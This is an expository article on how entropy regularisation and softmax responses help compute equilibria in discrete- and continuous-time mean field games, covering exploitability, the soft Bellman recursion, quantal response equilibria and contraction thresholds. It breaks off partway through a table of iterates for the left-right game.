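# Entropy regularisation as a way to compute equilibria in multi-agent and mean field games, in discrete and continuous time

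## Games, equilibria and two kinds of time

Entropy regularisation is a technique for computing equilibria of games. A game is any situation in which several agents make decisions and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The technique adds to each agent's objective a bonus proportional to the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures randomness and is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. The bonus makes each agent's best reply change gradually as the others change their behaviour, and procedures that would otherwise cycle can converge. They generally converge near, but not exactly to, an equilibrium of the original game.

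Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the technique with a small game. A large number of agents choose simultaneously between left and right, and each agent loses an amount proportional to the share of agents on its own side. If the game repeats and every agent plays the best reply to the previous round, the crowd never settles. When 80 per cent go left, the right side is emptier, so everyone goes right in the next round and then left in the one after. They keep switching sides forever, even though the game has an equilibrium in which each agent picks a side by tossing a fair coin.

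### Policies, best responses and exploitability

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the left–right game, it is a single number $p$, the probability of going left. When a very large population uses this policy, a share $p$ of the agents goes left. An agent that goes left receives $-p$, and an agent that goes right receives $-(1-p)$.

A best response is a policy that earns the most given everyone else's behaviour. Here it is "right" if $p > 1/2$, "left" if $p < 1/2$, and any mixture if $p = 1/2$. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. When all agents are alike and use the same policy, the condition is that the policy is a best response to itself. In the left–right game, only $p = 1/2$ satisfies this condition. An equilibrium need not be good for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the sentences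 used in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026), each prisoner serves three years in the only equilibrium, but would serve one year if both stayed silent.

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Write $J(\pi';\pi)$ for the expected total reward of one agent that uses $\pi'$ while everyone else uses $\pi$. Then

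$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi';\pi) - J(\pi;\pi),$$

which is the most an agent could gain by deviating from the policy everyone uses. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Take $p = 0.8$. An agent that follows the crowd's policy expects $-(0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2) = -0.68$, an agent that always goes right gets $-0.2$, and the exploitability is 0.48. At $p = 0.6$ it is 0.12, and at $p = 0.5$ it is zero.

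An approximate equilibrium, or $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, is a set of policies whose exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$, so $p = 0.6$ is a 0.12-equilibrium. Doubling every reward doubles the exploitability, so *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (Perrin, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) recommends comparing it with a reference value, such as the exploitability of the algorithm's initial policy.

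A policy can have low exploitability and still be far from its best response. At $p = 0.51$ an agent can gain only about 0.01, yet its best response is to go right with certainty, and this switches to always going left at $p = 0.49$. An entropy bonus replaces this jump with a softmax policy, in which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its value.

### A finite mean field game, step by step

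Each agent in the left–right game makes one choice that matters, but pedestrians, drivers and people in an epidemic make many, and each choice affects where they can go next. The number of joint configurations grows exponentially with the number of agents, so tracking every agent's position quickly becomes unmanageable. In the 2000s, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, proposed studying the limit of infinitely many identical agents. In this limit, called a mean field game, each agent reacts only to the mean field, which is the population's distribution over states as it evolves during the game.

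A finite mean field game in discrete time has these ingredients:

- a finite set of states $s$ and a finite set of actions $a$;
- a horizon $T$, so that play runs through the times $t = 0, 1, \dots, T$;
- an initial distribution $\mu_0$ of agents over states;
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a, \mu_t)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the population's distribution is $\mu_t$;
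- a reward $r(s, a, \mu_t)$.

A policy now assigns a probability $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ at each time $t$ and state $s$. It does not need to depend on the other agents, because in an infinite population their distribution evolves deterministically, so observing it would add no information.

If everyone follows $\pi$, the forward equation gives the mean field from one step to the next:

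$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s}\sum_{a} \mu_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a, \mu_t).$$

An epidemic model that Guo and Laurière use illustrates this. Agents are susceptible or infected, and a susceptible agent who socialises catches the disease with a probability proportional to the infected share. Suppose 10 per cent are infected, half of the susceptible agents socialise, the constant of proportionality is 0.8, and 30 per cent of the infected recover at each step. Then $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.036$ of the population becomes infected and $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$ stays infected, so the next mean field has 10.6 per cent infected.

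The backward equation runs the other way. Fix a mean field $\mu$ and let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the most an agent can still earn from time $t$ onwards if it starts in state $s$ with action $a$. At the final time there is nothing left but the last reward, so $Q_T(s,a) = r(s,a,\mu_T)$. Earlier values follow from later ones:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a,\mu_t) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,\mu_t)\,\max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(s',a').$$

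A policy that chooses only actions that maximise $Q_t(s,\cdot)$ is a best response to $\mu$. In Cui and Koeppl's formal version of the left–right game, all agents start in a central state, move to the left or right state, and incur the crowding penalty once there. By the backward equation, going left has value $-\mu_1(L)$ and going right has value $-\mu_1(R)$, where $\mu_1(L)$ and $\mu_1(R)$ are the shares of agents that arrive on the left and right.

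An equilibrium is a pair $(\pi, \mu)$ that satisfies both equations, so that $\pi$ is a best response to $\mu$ and $\mu$ is the mean field that $\pi$ generates. A single pass cannot find it, because the forward calculation starts from the known initial distribution and requires the policy at every time, while the backward calculation starts from the known final reward and requires the mean field at every time. A natural procedure is to guess a mean field, compute a best response backward, compute the mean field of that response forward, and repeat. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this loop, meaning that the mean field comes back unchanged. Guo and Laurière prove that at least one equilibrium exists whenever transitions and rewards depend continuously on the mean field. Their proof does not show that the loop will reach one, and in the left–right game the loop produces the swinging crowd.

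### Why the limit stands in for a large finite game

As the number of agents $N$ grows, random fluctuations in the population average out and a single agent's influence on the distribution shrinks like $1/N$. Suppose going right in the left–right game carries an extra penalty of 0.2. The mean field equilibrium is then $p = 0.6$, where both sides give a payoff of $-0.6$. With $N$ agents, each one also counts towards the crowd it joins, which makes going left slightly better than going right. An agent that switches to always going left gains $0.08/N$, which is 0.0008 with a hundred agents.

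Cui and Koeppl prove a general theorem of the same form. If rewards and transitions are continuous, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ a mean field equilibrium policy is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the $N$-agent game once $N$ is large enough. The result covers only deviations to policies that depend on time and the agent's own state.

*When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) bounds the exploitability of the mean field policy in the $N$-agent game by a quantity that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, assuming that rewards and transitions change at most in proportion to changes in the mean field. If each step of the dynamics can amplify a difference between two population distributions, the bound also grows exponentially with the horizon $H$, the number of steps. A sharper proof could not remove this growth in general, because the paper also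 constructs games in which the mean field policy stays exploitable by an amount proportional to $H$ unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$. For twenty steps, $2^H$ is about a million. These games are worst cases, and they rely on transitions that depend on the population. Still, a long game with such transitions needs a separate argument to show that its mean field solution is a good approximation for a few hundred agents.

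### Game time and learning time

This subject involves both game time, in which agents move, collect rewards and reach the horizon, and learning time, in which an algorithm revises the policy. One step of learning time usually covers a whole play of the game. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) uses these two names and warns against confusing them.

Time in the game and time in the learning process can each be discrete or continuous, and "continuous time" in a title may refer to either. The "continuous time analysis" by Perrin and colleagues describes learning with a differential equation, but the agents move in discrete steps. In *Approximately Solving Continuous-Time Mean Field Games with Finite State Spaces* (Eich, Fabian and colleagues, 2026), the phrase refers to the game. *Learning Mean-Field Games through Mean-Field Actor-Critic Flow* (Zhou, Zhou and Hu, 2025)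 treats both times as continuous and gives each its own variable.

| | Discrete learning time | Continuous learning time |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete game time** | Cui and Koeppl: agents move in steps; the algorithm recomputes the policy in rounds | Perrin and colleagues: agents move in steps; the average policy follows a differential equation |
| **Continuous game time** | Eich and colleagues: agents can jump between states at any instant; the algorithm works in rounds | Zhou and colleagues: agents follow a stochastic differential equation; policy, values and distribution all change continuously |

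When game time becomes continuous, the forward and backward equations become differential equations but keep their roles. Making learning time continuous leaves the game unchanged but turns the algorithm into an idealisation, since a computer can only take discrete steps. This idealisation can hide oscillations. In the left–right game, if the crowd moved continuously towards its best response, $p$ would move to 1/2 and stay there. It swings only because the crowd jumps all the way to its best response at each learning step.

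A convergence theorem in continuous learning time therefore does not automatically apply to the discrete algorithm that a computer runs. *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (Perolat, Perrin and colleagues, 2021) proves convergence for a differential equation and then tests a discrete algorithm. Perrin and colleagues prove that exploitability falls like $1/t$ in continuous learning time, but only conjecture a slower rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$ for the discrete version.

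### Contraction, monotonicity and last-iterate convergence

A contraction is a map $F$ that brings any two points closer by a fixed factor: $d(F(x),F(y)) \le c\,d(x,y)$ for some $c < 1$, where $d$ is a distance. Banach's fixed-point theorem states that a contraction on a complete space (one with no missing limit points) has exactly one fixed point $x^*$, and that repeating the map from any start $x_0$ leads there, with

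$$d(x_k, x^*) \le c^k\, d(x_0, x^*).$$

Each step is at most $c$ times as long as the one before, so the iterates converge. There cannot be two fixed points, because the map would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. With $c = 1/2$, ten rounds cut the error by a factor of about a thousand. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) uses the theorem to prove that the equilibrium mean field is unique and that the iterates converge to it geometrically. The exact best-response loop of the left–right game is not a contraction, because it sends the nearby mean fields $p = 0.51$ and $p = 0.49$ to opposite sides.

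Monotonicity is a condition on the rewards of a mean field game, and in words it means that crowding into a state or action lowers its reward. Let $\nu$ and $\nu'$ be two distributions of the population over state–action pairs, with $\mu$ and $\mu'$ the corresponding distributions over states. The Lasry–Lions condition is

$$\sum_{s,a}\bigl(r(s,a,\mu)-r(s,a,\mu')\bigr)\bigl(\nu(s,a)-\nu'(s,a)\bigr)\le 0.$$

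In the one-move left–right game, comparing shares $p$ and $q$ gives $-2(p-q)^2$, so the condition holds. Guo and Laurière show that all equilibria share one mean field if the inequality is strict for distinct distributions and transitions do not depend on the population. The weak inequality allows many equilibria. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is an equilibrium. Games that reward herding violate the condition. If agents in the left–right game gained from making the same choice as others, "all left" and "all right" would both be equilibria. Monotonicity alone does not guarantee that an algorithm converges, since the left–right game is monotone and the best-response loop still oscillates.

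Last-iterate convergence means that the current policy converges, and not only the average of all policies so far. In the swinging crowd example, the policies alternate between "left" and "right" and never settle, while their running average approaches the fair coin, which is the equilibrium. When a policy is a small table of probabilities, an algorithm can compute and return the average. Isobe, Abe and Ariu (2024) point out in *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* that this is harder with a neural network, because the policy depends nonlinearly on the network's parameters. Averaging the parameters of two networks therefore does not in general produce the average of their policies.

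## How an entropy term smooths the best response

The exact best response in the left–right game jumps at one half because the agent maximises expected reward alone, so even a tiny difference in value determines its choice. An entropy bonus rewards randomising, so the agent approaches a deterministic choice only as one action becomes clearly better than the other.

### The softmax policy and the log-sum-exp

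Take one agent in one state, with a finite set $A$ of actions whose values are $q(a)$. With an entropy term, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$F(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)+\tau H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

The temperature $\tau>0$ is the weight on the entropy $H$. To find the maximum, define

$$\sigma(a)=\frac{\exp(q(a)/\tau)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \exp(q(b)/\tau).$$

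Taking logarithms gives $q(a)=\tau\log\sigma(a)+\tau\log Z$, and substituting this into $F$ gives

$$F(\pi)=\tau\log Z-\tau\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\sigma(a)}.$$

The last sum is the relative entropy of $\pi$ with respect to $\sigma$, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\sigma$. The unique maximiser is therefore $\sigma$, the softmax policy. The maximum value is $\tau\log Z=\tau\log\sum_a\exp(q(a)/\tau)$, the log-sum-exp, which replaces the ordinary maximum from here on.

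With two actions of value 1 and 0, the results are:

| $\tau$ | Probability of the better action | Expected value lost | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000005 |
| 0.01 | $1-4\times10^{-44}$ | $4\times10^{-44}$ | $1+4\times10^{-46}$ |

At $\tau=0.1$ the policy is already almost a best response, because the gap between the two values is ten times the temperature. The policy depends only on this ratio, so a temperature is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. If all rewards double, $\tau$ must also double to leave the policy unchanged.

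### Pulling towards a reference policy

Plain entropy pulls towards the uniform policy. To pull towards some other reference policy $\rho$, the agent pays a penalty for departing from it and maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,q(a)-\tau\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

Let $\sigma(a)$ now be proportional to $\rho(a)\exp(q(a)/\tau)$. The same substitution shows that $\sigma$ is the unique maximiser and that the optimal value is $\tau\log\sum_a\rho(a)\exp(q(a)/\tau)$. If $\rho$ is uniform, the penalty equals $\tau\log|A|-\tau H(\pi)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Subtracting this penalty is the same as adding the entropy bonus, up to a constant, so the optimal policy is the plain softmax.

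Suppose the reference policy $\rho$ chooses the better of the two actions above only 10 per cent of the time. The regularised agent chooses it 23 per cent of the time at $\tau=1$ and 99.96 per cent of the time at $\tau=0.1$. The agent stays close to $\rho$ at high temperatures and increasingly favours the higher-valued action as the temperature falls. An action with zero probability under $\rho$ stays at zero whatever its value, which is why Cui and Koeppl require a reference policy that gives every action some probability. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) describes work that uses a known human strategy as the reference, so that the computed strategies stay close to human play.

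### A bounded bonus and a bounded rate of change

The entropy of a policy lies between 0 and $\log|A|$. The upper limit holds because $\log|A|-H(\pi)$ is the relative entropy of $\pi$ with respect to the uniform policy, which cannot be negative. The bonus in one step is therefore between 0 and $\tau\log|A|$, and

$$\max_a q(a)\;\le\;\tau\log\sum_a\exp(q(a)/\tau)\;\le\;\max_a q(a)+\tau\log|A|.$$

A softmax policy gives up at most $\tau\log|A|$ of expected value, because its value plus its entropy bonus is at least $\max_a q(a)$, the value of the best action, and the bonus is at most $\tau\log|A|$. With two actions the bound is $0.69\tau$, but the true loss is never more than about $0.28\tau$, reached when the two values differ by about $1.3\tau$. The loss is smaller on either side of that gap because choosing the worse action loses little value when the two are close and rarely happens when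 they are far apart. In a game with many steps the bonuses add up, so the total bias also depends on the horizon.

The second property limits how far the policy can move when the values change. For any two lists of values $q$ and $q'$, with softmax policies $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$,

$$\sum_a|\sigma(a)-\sigma'(a)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{\tau}\max_a|q(a)-q'(a)|.$$

The left side is the $\ell_1$ distance between the policies, and the maximum on the right is the sup norm of the change in values. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* derives the bound from the fact that the softmax is the gradient of the log-sum-exp. Move the values in a direction $v$ whose entries all lie between $-1$ and $1$. Differentiating the softmax shows that the probability of action $a$ changes at the rate

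$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\sigma(a)\bigl(v(a)-\bar v\bigr),\qquad \bar v=\sum_b\sigma(b)v(b).$$

Summing the absolute values gives $1/\tau$ times the average distance of $v$ from its mean. That average is at most the standard deviation of $v$, which cannot exceed 1 for numbers between $-1$ and $1$. Adding up these changes along the straight line from $q'$ to $q$ gives the bound. No smaller constant works in general, because with two actions of equal value, raising one by a small $h$ and lowering the other by $h$ moves the policy by almost exactly $h/\tau$.

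No such bound holds for the exact best response. In the left–right game, it jumps by an $\ell_1$ distance of 2 between $p=0.51$ and $p=0.49$, although each action's value changes by only 0.02. Moving both values of $p$ closer to one half, one on each side, makes the change in action values arbitrarily small, but the jump stays the same size. The softmax policy at $\tau=0.1$ goes left with probability 0.45 at $p=0.51$ and 0.55 at $p=0.49$, an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.199, which is within the bound of 0.2.

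Raising the temperature makes the response steadier, which helps an iteration converge, but it also moves the policy further from a true best response.

### Several steps: the soft Bellman recursion

When an agent makes several decisions, it earns an entropy bonus at each one. At the last decision it faces the one-step problem above, and the log-sum-exp is the most it can get from its reward and bonus together. One step earlier, that number takes the place of the best future reward. For a fixed mean field $\mu$, the backward equation becomes

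$$Q^\tau_t(s,a)=r(s,a,\mu_t)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t)\,V^\tau_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V^\tau_t(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\bigl(Q^\tau_t(s,a)/\tau\bigr),$$

starting from $Q^\tau_T(s,a)=r(s,a,\mu_T)$. This is the soft Bellman recursion. The optimal policy at every time and state is the softmax of $Q^\tau_t(s,\cdot)$. With a reference policy, the factor $\rho_t(a\mid s)$ goes in front of each exponential, both in $V^\tau_t$ and in the policy. The forward equation for the mean field stays as it was, and in continuous game time the recursion becomes a differential equation.

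If no value changes by more than $c$, the log-sum-exp changes by at most $c$, as does the ordinary maximum. An error in the later values therefore does not grow as the recursion averages it and passes it back. However, the entropy term does not make this calculation converge faster. In games with long-run average rewards, where the agent repeats the recursion until the values settle, *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* obtains the same guaranteed rate with the log-sum-exp as with the maximum. The entropy term helps by changing how the resulting policy reacts to a change in the population.

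### Softmax without an entropy term

A simpler way to smooth the best response is to compute the ordinary values $Q_t$, with the maximum in the recursion, and apply the softmax only afterwards. The resulting Boltzmann policy also uses a softmax to choose actions at each step, but its values exclude future entropy bonuses and are computed as if the agent will act optimally later, although it will still be randomising.

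The Boltzmann policy and the soft recursion can favour different first moves. In a two-step example, the agent has two options worth 1 each after a first move $a$, and one option worth 1.2 and another worth 0 after a first move $b$. The best later options are worth 1 and 1.2, so at $\tau=1$ the Boltzmann policy chooses $a$ with probability 0.45. The soft recursion gives $1+\log 2=1.69$ after $a$ and $\log(e^{1.2}+1)=1.46$ after $b$, so the agent chooses $a$ with probability 0.56. An agent with an entropy bonus prefers $a$ because it can then randomise between two equally good options without giving up any reward.

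The two policies are the same at the last decision, where both sets of values equal the final reward, so they are the same in any game with a single decision. They are also the same at an earlier decision if the soft value exceeds the ordinary value by the same amount in every state the agent might reach next, because adding a constant to all values leaves a softmax unchanged. This happens in the formal left–right game. Whichever side an agent reaches, its last action does not affect its reward, so the soft value is higher by $\tau\log 2$ on both sides.

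Cui and Koeppl prove that both kinds of policy have an equilibrium at every positive temperature. An equilibrium here is a mean field that reproduces itself when all agents respond to it with that kind of policy. It is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game only when the objective includes the entropy term. Each agent then maximises that objective, and an algorithm can measure how much an agent could still gain in the modified game.

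### Quantal response equilibrium

Game theorists first used softmax responses to describe human error. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, took statistical models of noisy individual choice and applied them to games. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and they correctly expect the others to do the same. In the logit version, player $i$ chooses action $j$ with probability

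$$\pi_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\lambda u_{ij}(\pi))}{\sum_k\exp(\lambda u_{ik}(\pi))},$$

where $u_{ij}(\pi)$ is the expected payoff of that action when the other players follow $\pi$. The precision $\lambda$ is $1/\tau$, so a logit quantal response equilibrium is exactly a regularised equilibrium of a finite game.

The concept was meant to fit experiments. In the centipede game, two players take turns to end the game or to pass and let the total payoff grow. In every Nash equilibrium the first player ends the game at once, but fewer than 10 per cent do so in the laboratory, according to Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. A logit player can pass instead, and makes errors that lose a lot of payoff less often than errors that lose little.

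The same probabilities have two interpretations. In the first, the player misjudges each payoff by an independent random error and picks the action that looks best. If the errors follow an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are a softmax, as Daskalakis and colleagues explain. In the second, the player sees the payoffs perfectly and earns a bonus for randomising. Both give the same choice probabilities, so theorems about one apply to the other.

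The choice of entropy as the bonus is debatable. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) calls both the logit form and the entropy cost behind it somewhat arbitrary. *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) offers a defence. If people playing several games at once consider each one separately, then under mild further assumptions they must follow Nash equilibria, logit quantal response equilibria or generalisations of these that allow for attitudes to risk. For computing equilibria, the smoothness that the noise provides matters more than its realism.

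*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extends the concept to games with several moves by treating each decision point as a separate player who responds to the others' noisy behaviour. In the two-step example, the agent at the first move expects its later self to pick the worthless option sometimes, so move $b$ is worth 0.92 and the agent chooses $a$ with probability 0.52. That probability lies between those given by the Boltzmann policy and the policy with an entropy term, so the phrase "a softmax policy" is ambiguous in a game with several steps unless the values that go into it are specified.

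### The path from the uniform policy to a Nash equilibrium

At infinite temperature every player chooses uniformly. In the left–right game with an extra penalty of 0.2 for going right, the Nash equilibrium is $p=0.6$. The regularised equilibrium approaches it as $\tau$ falls, from $p=0.533$ at $\tau=1$ to 0.583 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.598 at $\tau=0.01$.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that any limit of logit equilibria as $\tau$ goes to zero is a Nash equilibrium. In almost all games, exactly one curve of logit equilibria starts at the uniform policy, and it leads to a single Nash equilibrium. Bland and Turocy (2024) explain in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that the number of logit equilibria at a given temperature is generically odd. Any other curve connects two Nash equilibria, so it must turn back at some positive temperature.

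A stag hunt shows how the path selects an equilibrium. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3, and one who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. "Both stag" and "both hare" are equilibria, and in a third each hunter chooses stag with probability 3/4. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, stag is worth 2 on average and hare 3, so the path moves towards hare from the start. At $\tau=1$ each hunter chooses stag with probability 0.06, and the path ends at "both hare", although both hunters would get more from "both stag". Below $\tau\approx0.28$ two more logit equilibria exist, but they lie on a separate curve that joins "both stag" to the mixed equilibrium, so a procedure that follows the path from the uniform policy does not reach them.

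"Both hare" is the risk-dominant equilibrium here. Risk dominance compares the products of the players' losses from deviating alone, which are $3\times3$ for hare and $1\times1$ for stag. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) showed that the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two actions if the quantal responses satisfy a monotonicity property. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) showed that it does not always do so. Suppose players 1 and 2 get 16 and 1 if both choose the first action, 5 and 4 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. The second outcome is risk-dominant, since $5\times4$ exceeds $16\times1$, but the logit path ends at the first. Player 1 has much more at stake, so at a common temperature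 player 1 commits earlier and player 2 then adapts. Rescaling one player's payoffs would leave the Nash equilibria and the risk-dominant outcome unchanged, but it could change where the path ends.

The path from the uniform policy can also turn back, so following it requires raising the temperature $\tau$ for a while. Lowering $\tau$ steadily past such a turn forces a jump to another equilibrium. A game with only one Nash equilibrium can still have several regularised equilibria. Harris, McCallum and Harre, in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, found multiple logit equilibria in such games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

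The software package Gambit implements Turocy's method, which can follow such turns. The method predicts the next point from the direction of the curve and corrects the prediction with Newton's method. It measures its steps along the curve instead of in $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ can rise or fall. The calculation requires the effect of every player's action on the expected payoff of every other action, and Bland and Turocy report that computing these payoffs takes most of the running time. Repeating the softmax response also works at high temperatures, because the response is then a contraction, but in general it may fail to converge.

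In *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) give an algorithm that avoids computing all the payoffs. It lowers the temperature in steps, and at each step it uses sampled play to reduce the average amount a player could gain by deviating in the regularised game. They approximated equilibria in games with up to seven players and 21 actions each, or almost two billion outcomes. Their convergence proof covers only a simpler version with exact gradients, and its assumptions include that the path of equilibria has no turning points.

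*Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) extends path-following to games with several moves. It uses sequences of actions instead of complete plans, because the number of sequences grows only linearly with the size of the game tree, while the number of plans grows exponentially. Each player maximises $(1-t)$ times the expected payoff plus $t$ times the entropy of its choices, which corresponds to a temperature of $t/(1-t)$. The entropy at each decision point is weighted by the probability that the player's own earlier choices lead there. As $t$ falls from 1 to 0, the path leads to a Nash equilibrium.

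Other methods replace entropy with a logarithmic penalty that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) adapts John Harsanyi's logarithmic tracing procedure in this way. Its path leads to a perfect equilibrium, which survives small mistakes by the other players. The choice of penalty can affect which equilibrium the path reaches. Zhang and Hofbauer found that, in a coordination game with two players and two actions, the path under a logarithmic penalty selects the equilibrium with the larger sum of the square roots of the payoffs.

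## Why best responses cycle in discrete-time mean field games, and how regularisation stops it

Each round of the loop that looks for a mean field equilibrium applies the map $\Gamma=\Psi\circ\Phi$, where $\Phi$ takes a mean field to a policy that responds to it and $\Psi$ takes a policy to the mean field it generates. Most earlier work on computing these equilibria assumed that $\Gamma$ is a contraction, so that the loop converges from any start. Cui and Koeppl proved that in a finite game with exact best responses, $\Gamma$ cannot be a contraction unless it sends every mean field to the same one.

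### A map that jumps cannot contract

A map is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and it is a contraction if that multiple is below 1. Cui and Koeppl prove that if the best responses given by $\Phi$ all come from a finite set of policies, then $\Gamma$ is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous.

The usual ways of choosing a best response satisfy the assumption. With finitely many times, states and actions, only finitely many policies pick a single action at each time and state, and only finitely many split evenly between tied actions.

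Finitely many policies generate finitely many mean fields, so any two different outputs of $\Gamma$ are at least some distance $\delta>0$ apart. If we divide the straight line between two mean fields with different outputs into $n$ equal steps, the output must change by at least $\delta$ at one of these steps, while the input changes by only $1/n$ of the line's length. Since $n$ can be as large as we like, the ratio of output change to input change is unbounded.

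The loop can converge even when the best-response map jumps. If agents in the left–right game gained from joining the majority, the best response would still jump at $p=1/2$, but the loop would settle after one round on whichever side had more agents at the start. The theorem therefore rules out a proof by contraction, but whether the loop cycles depends on the game.

Cycles can also be longer than the two steps of the left–right game. Cui and Koeppl adapt a version of rock–paper–scissors from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. An agent's score is twice the share of agents it beats, minus the share that beats it. Playing paper doubles this score, and playing scissors triples it. If the population starts with equal shares, scissors is the best response. Rock is then best against a population of scissors, paper against a population of rocks, and scissors against a population of papers, so the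 best responses cycle through all three forever.

The jump arises because the set of actions is finite. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* describes earlier work by Anahtarci and colleagues on games with continuous actions, such as choosing a speed. They assume that costs curve upwards strongly enough in the action (strong convexity), so the best action shifts gradually as the population changes. An agent choosing between left and right can only shift gradually by changing the probability of each, and an agent that maximises exactly has no reason to do so.

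### The contraction theorem and its threshold

An entropy term makes the probabilities shift gradually. Cui and Koeppl's second theorem assumes that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz continuous in the mean field. With a softmax response, $\Gamma$ is then a contraction whenever

$$\tau>\frac{|A|\,(|A|-1)\,K_Q\,K_\Psi\,\rho_{\max}^2}{2\,\rho_{\min}^2}.$$

The constants have these meanings:

- $K_Q$ is the most that any action value can change per unit of change in the mean field. It is large when rewards or transitions react strongly to the crowd.
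- $K_\Psi$ is the most that the mean field can change per unit of change in the policy.
- $|A|$ is the number of actions.
- $\rho_{\max}$ and $\rho_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest probabilities that the reference policy gives to any action. They are equal for plain entropy and then cancel.

The distance between two policies is their largest $\ell_1$ distance over all times and states, and the distance between two mean fields is their largest $\ell_1$ distance over all times. Cui and Koeppl define both with an extra factor of one half, but they omit it in their proof and worked example.

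The formula comes from following a small change in the mean field once round the loop. A change of size $d$ moves each action value by at most $K_Q d$. The softmax probability of one action depends on the $|A|-1$ differences between its value and the others, and each difference moves by at most $2K_Q d$. With a uniform reference policy, the probability responds to each difference at a rate of at most $1/(4\tau)$, so it changes by at most $(|A|-1)K_Q d/(2\tau)$. Summing over all $|A|$ actions bounds the change in the policy, and $\Psi$ multiplies that change by at most $K_\Psi$. When $\tau$ is above the threshold, the resulting change in the mean field is smaller than $d$.

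The theorem covers both the policy with an entropy term and the Boltzmann policy, which applies the softmax to ordinary values. For the policy with an entropy term, it also requires fixing a minimum temperature in advance, because the proof's estimate of $K_Q$ grows very quickly as $\tau$ falls.

Most of these extra factors come from the proof and not from the game. The softmax bound in the previous section limits the $\ell_1$ change in the policy to $1/\tau$ times the largest change in any action value, for any number of actions. The reference policy also drops out. Since $\rho(a)\exp(q(a)/\tau)$ equals $\exp\bigl((q(a)+\tau\log\rho(a))/\tau\bigr)$, it only adds a fixed amount to each value, and this amount cancels when we compare two lists of values. The minimum temperature is unnecessary because the log-sum-exp never magnifies a change in values. The simpler condition

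$$\tau>K_Q\,K_\Psi$$

is therefore enough. With ten actions and plain entropy it is 45 times weaker than the original. With two actions and a reference policy of 90 and 10 per cent, it is 81 times weaker.

Neither version helps if a tiny change in the population can make the reward jump, as when it reverses the outcome of a majority vote. The action values then jump too, so no finite $K_Q$ exists, and Cui and Koeppl note that their method offers no solution. Their model also excludes common noise, meaning random events, such as weather, that affect all agents at once.

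### The left–right game at different temperatures

In the symmetric left–right game, going left is worth $-p$ and going right is worth $-(1-p)$. The softmax response turns a share $p$ on the left into

$$p\;\mapsto\;\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl((2p-1)/\tau\bigr)}.$$

The fair coin $p=1/2$ is a fixed point at every temperature. The slope of the map there is $-1/(2\tau)$, and the map is less steep everywhere else. It is therefore a contraction exactly when $\tau>1/2$. The minus sign means that the crowd still overshoots to the other side in every round, but above this temperature each overshoot is smaller than the last. Starting from 80 per cent on the left, the share on the left develops as follows:

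| Round | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.6$ | $\tau=0.4$ | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
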